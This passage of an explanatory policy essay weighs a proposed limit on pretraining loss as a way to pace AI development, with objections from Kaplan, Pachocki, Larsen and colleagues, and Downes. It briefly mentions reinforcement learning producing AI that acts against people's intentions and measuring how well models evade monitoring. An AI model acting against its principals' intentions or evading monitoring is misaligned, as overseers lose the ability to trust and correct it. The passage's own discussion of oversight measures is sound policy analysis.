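The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. By Sandberg's standard, the brake could give a false alarm for GPT-4.5 and miss o3.

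Kaplan has two further objections. A company could easily evade the limit by training a model so that its loss looked worse although the model was just as capable. And if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

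He suggests also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measures reflect people's worries more directly than loss does, but they take longer to measure and are harder to agree on. A company can read off the loss at any moment, whereas METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much research had accelerated.

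Pachocki acknowledged several of the weaknesses, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). He noted that different companies' scores are hard to compare, that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, consider a simple limit on perplexity better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing down, and would accept it as one part of a larger set of rules.

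The education researcher Stephen Downes is harsher. In *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This seems too dismissive, because the plan would at least make companies prove something before they went on. But he is right that a limit without a number doesn't yet limit anything. Constantin reports that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.
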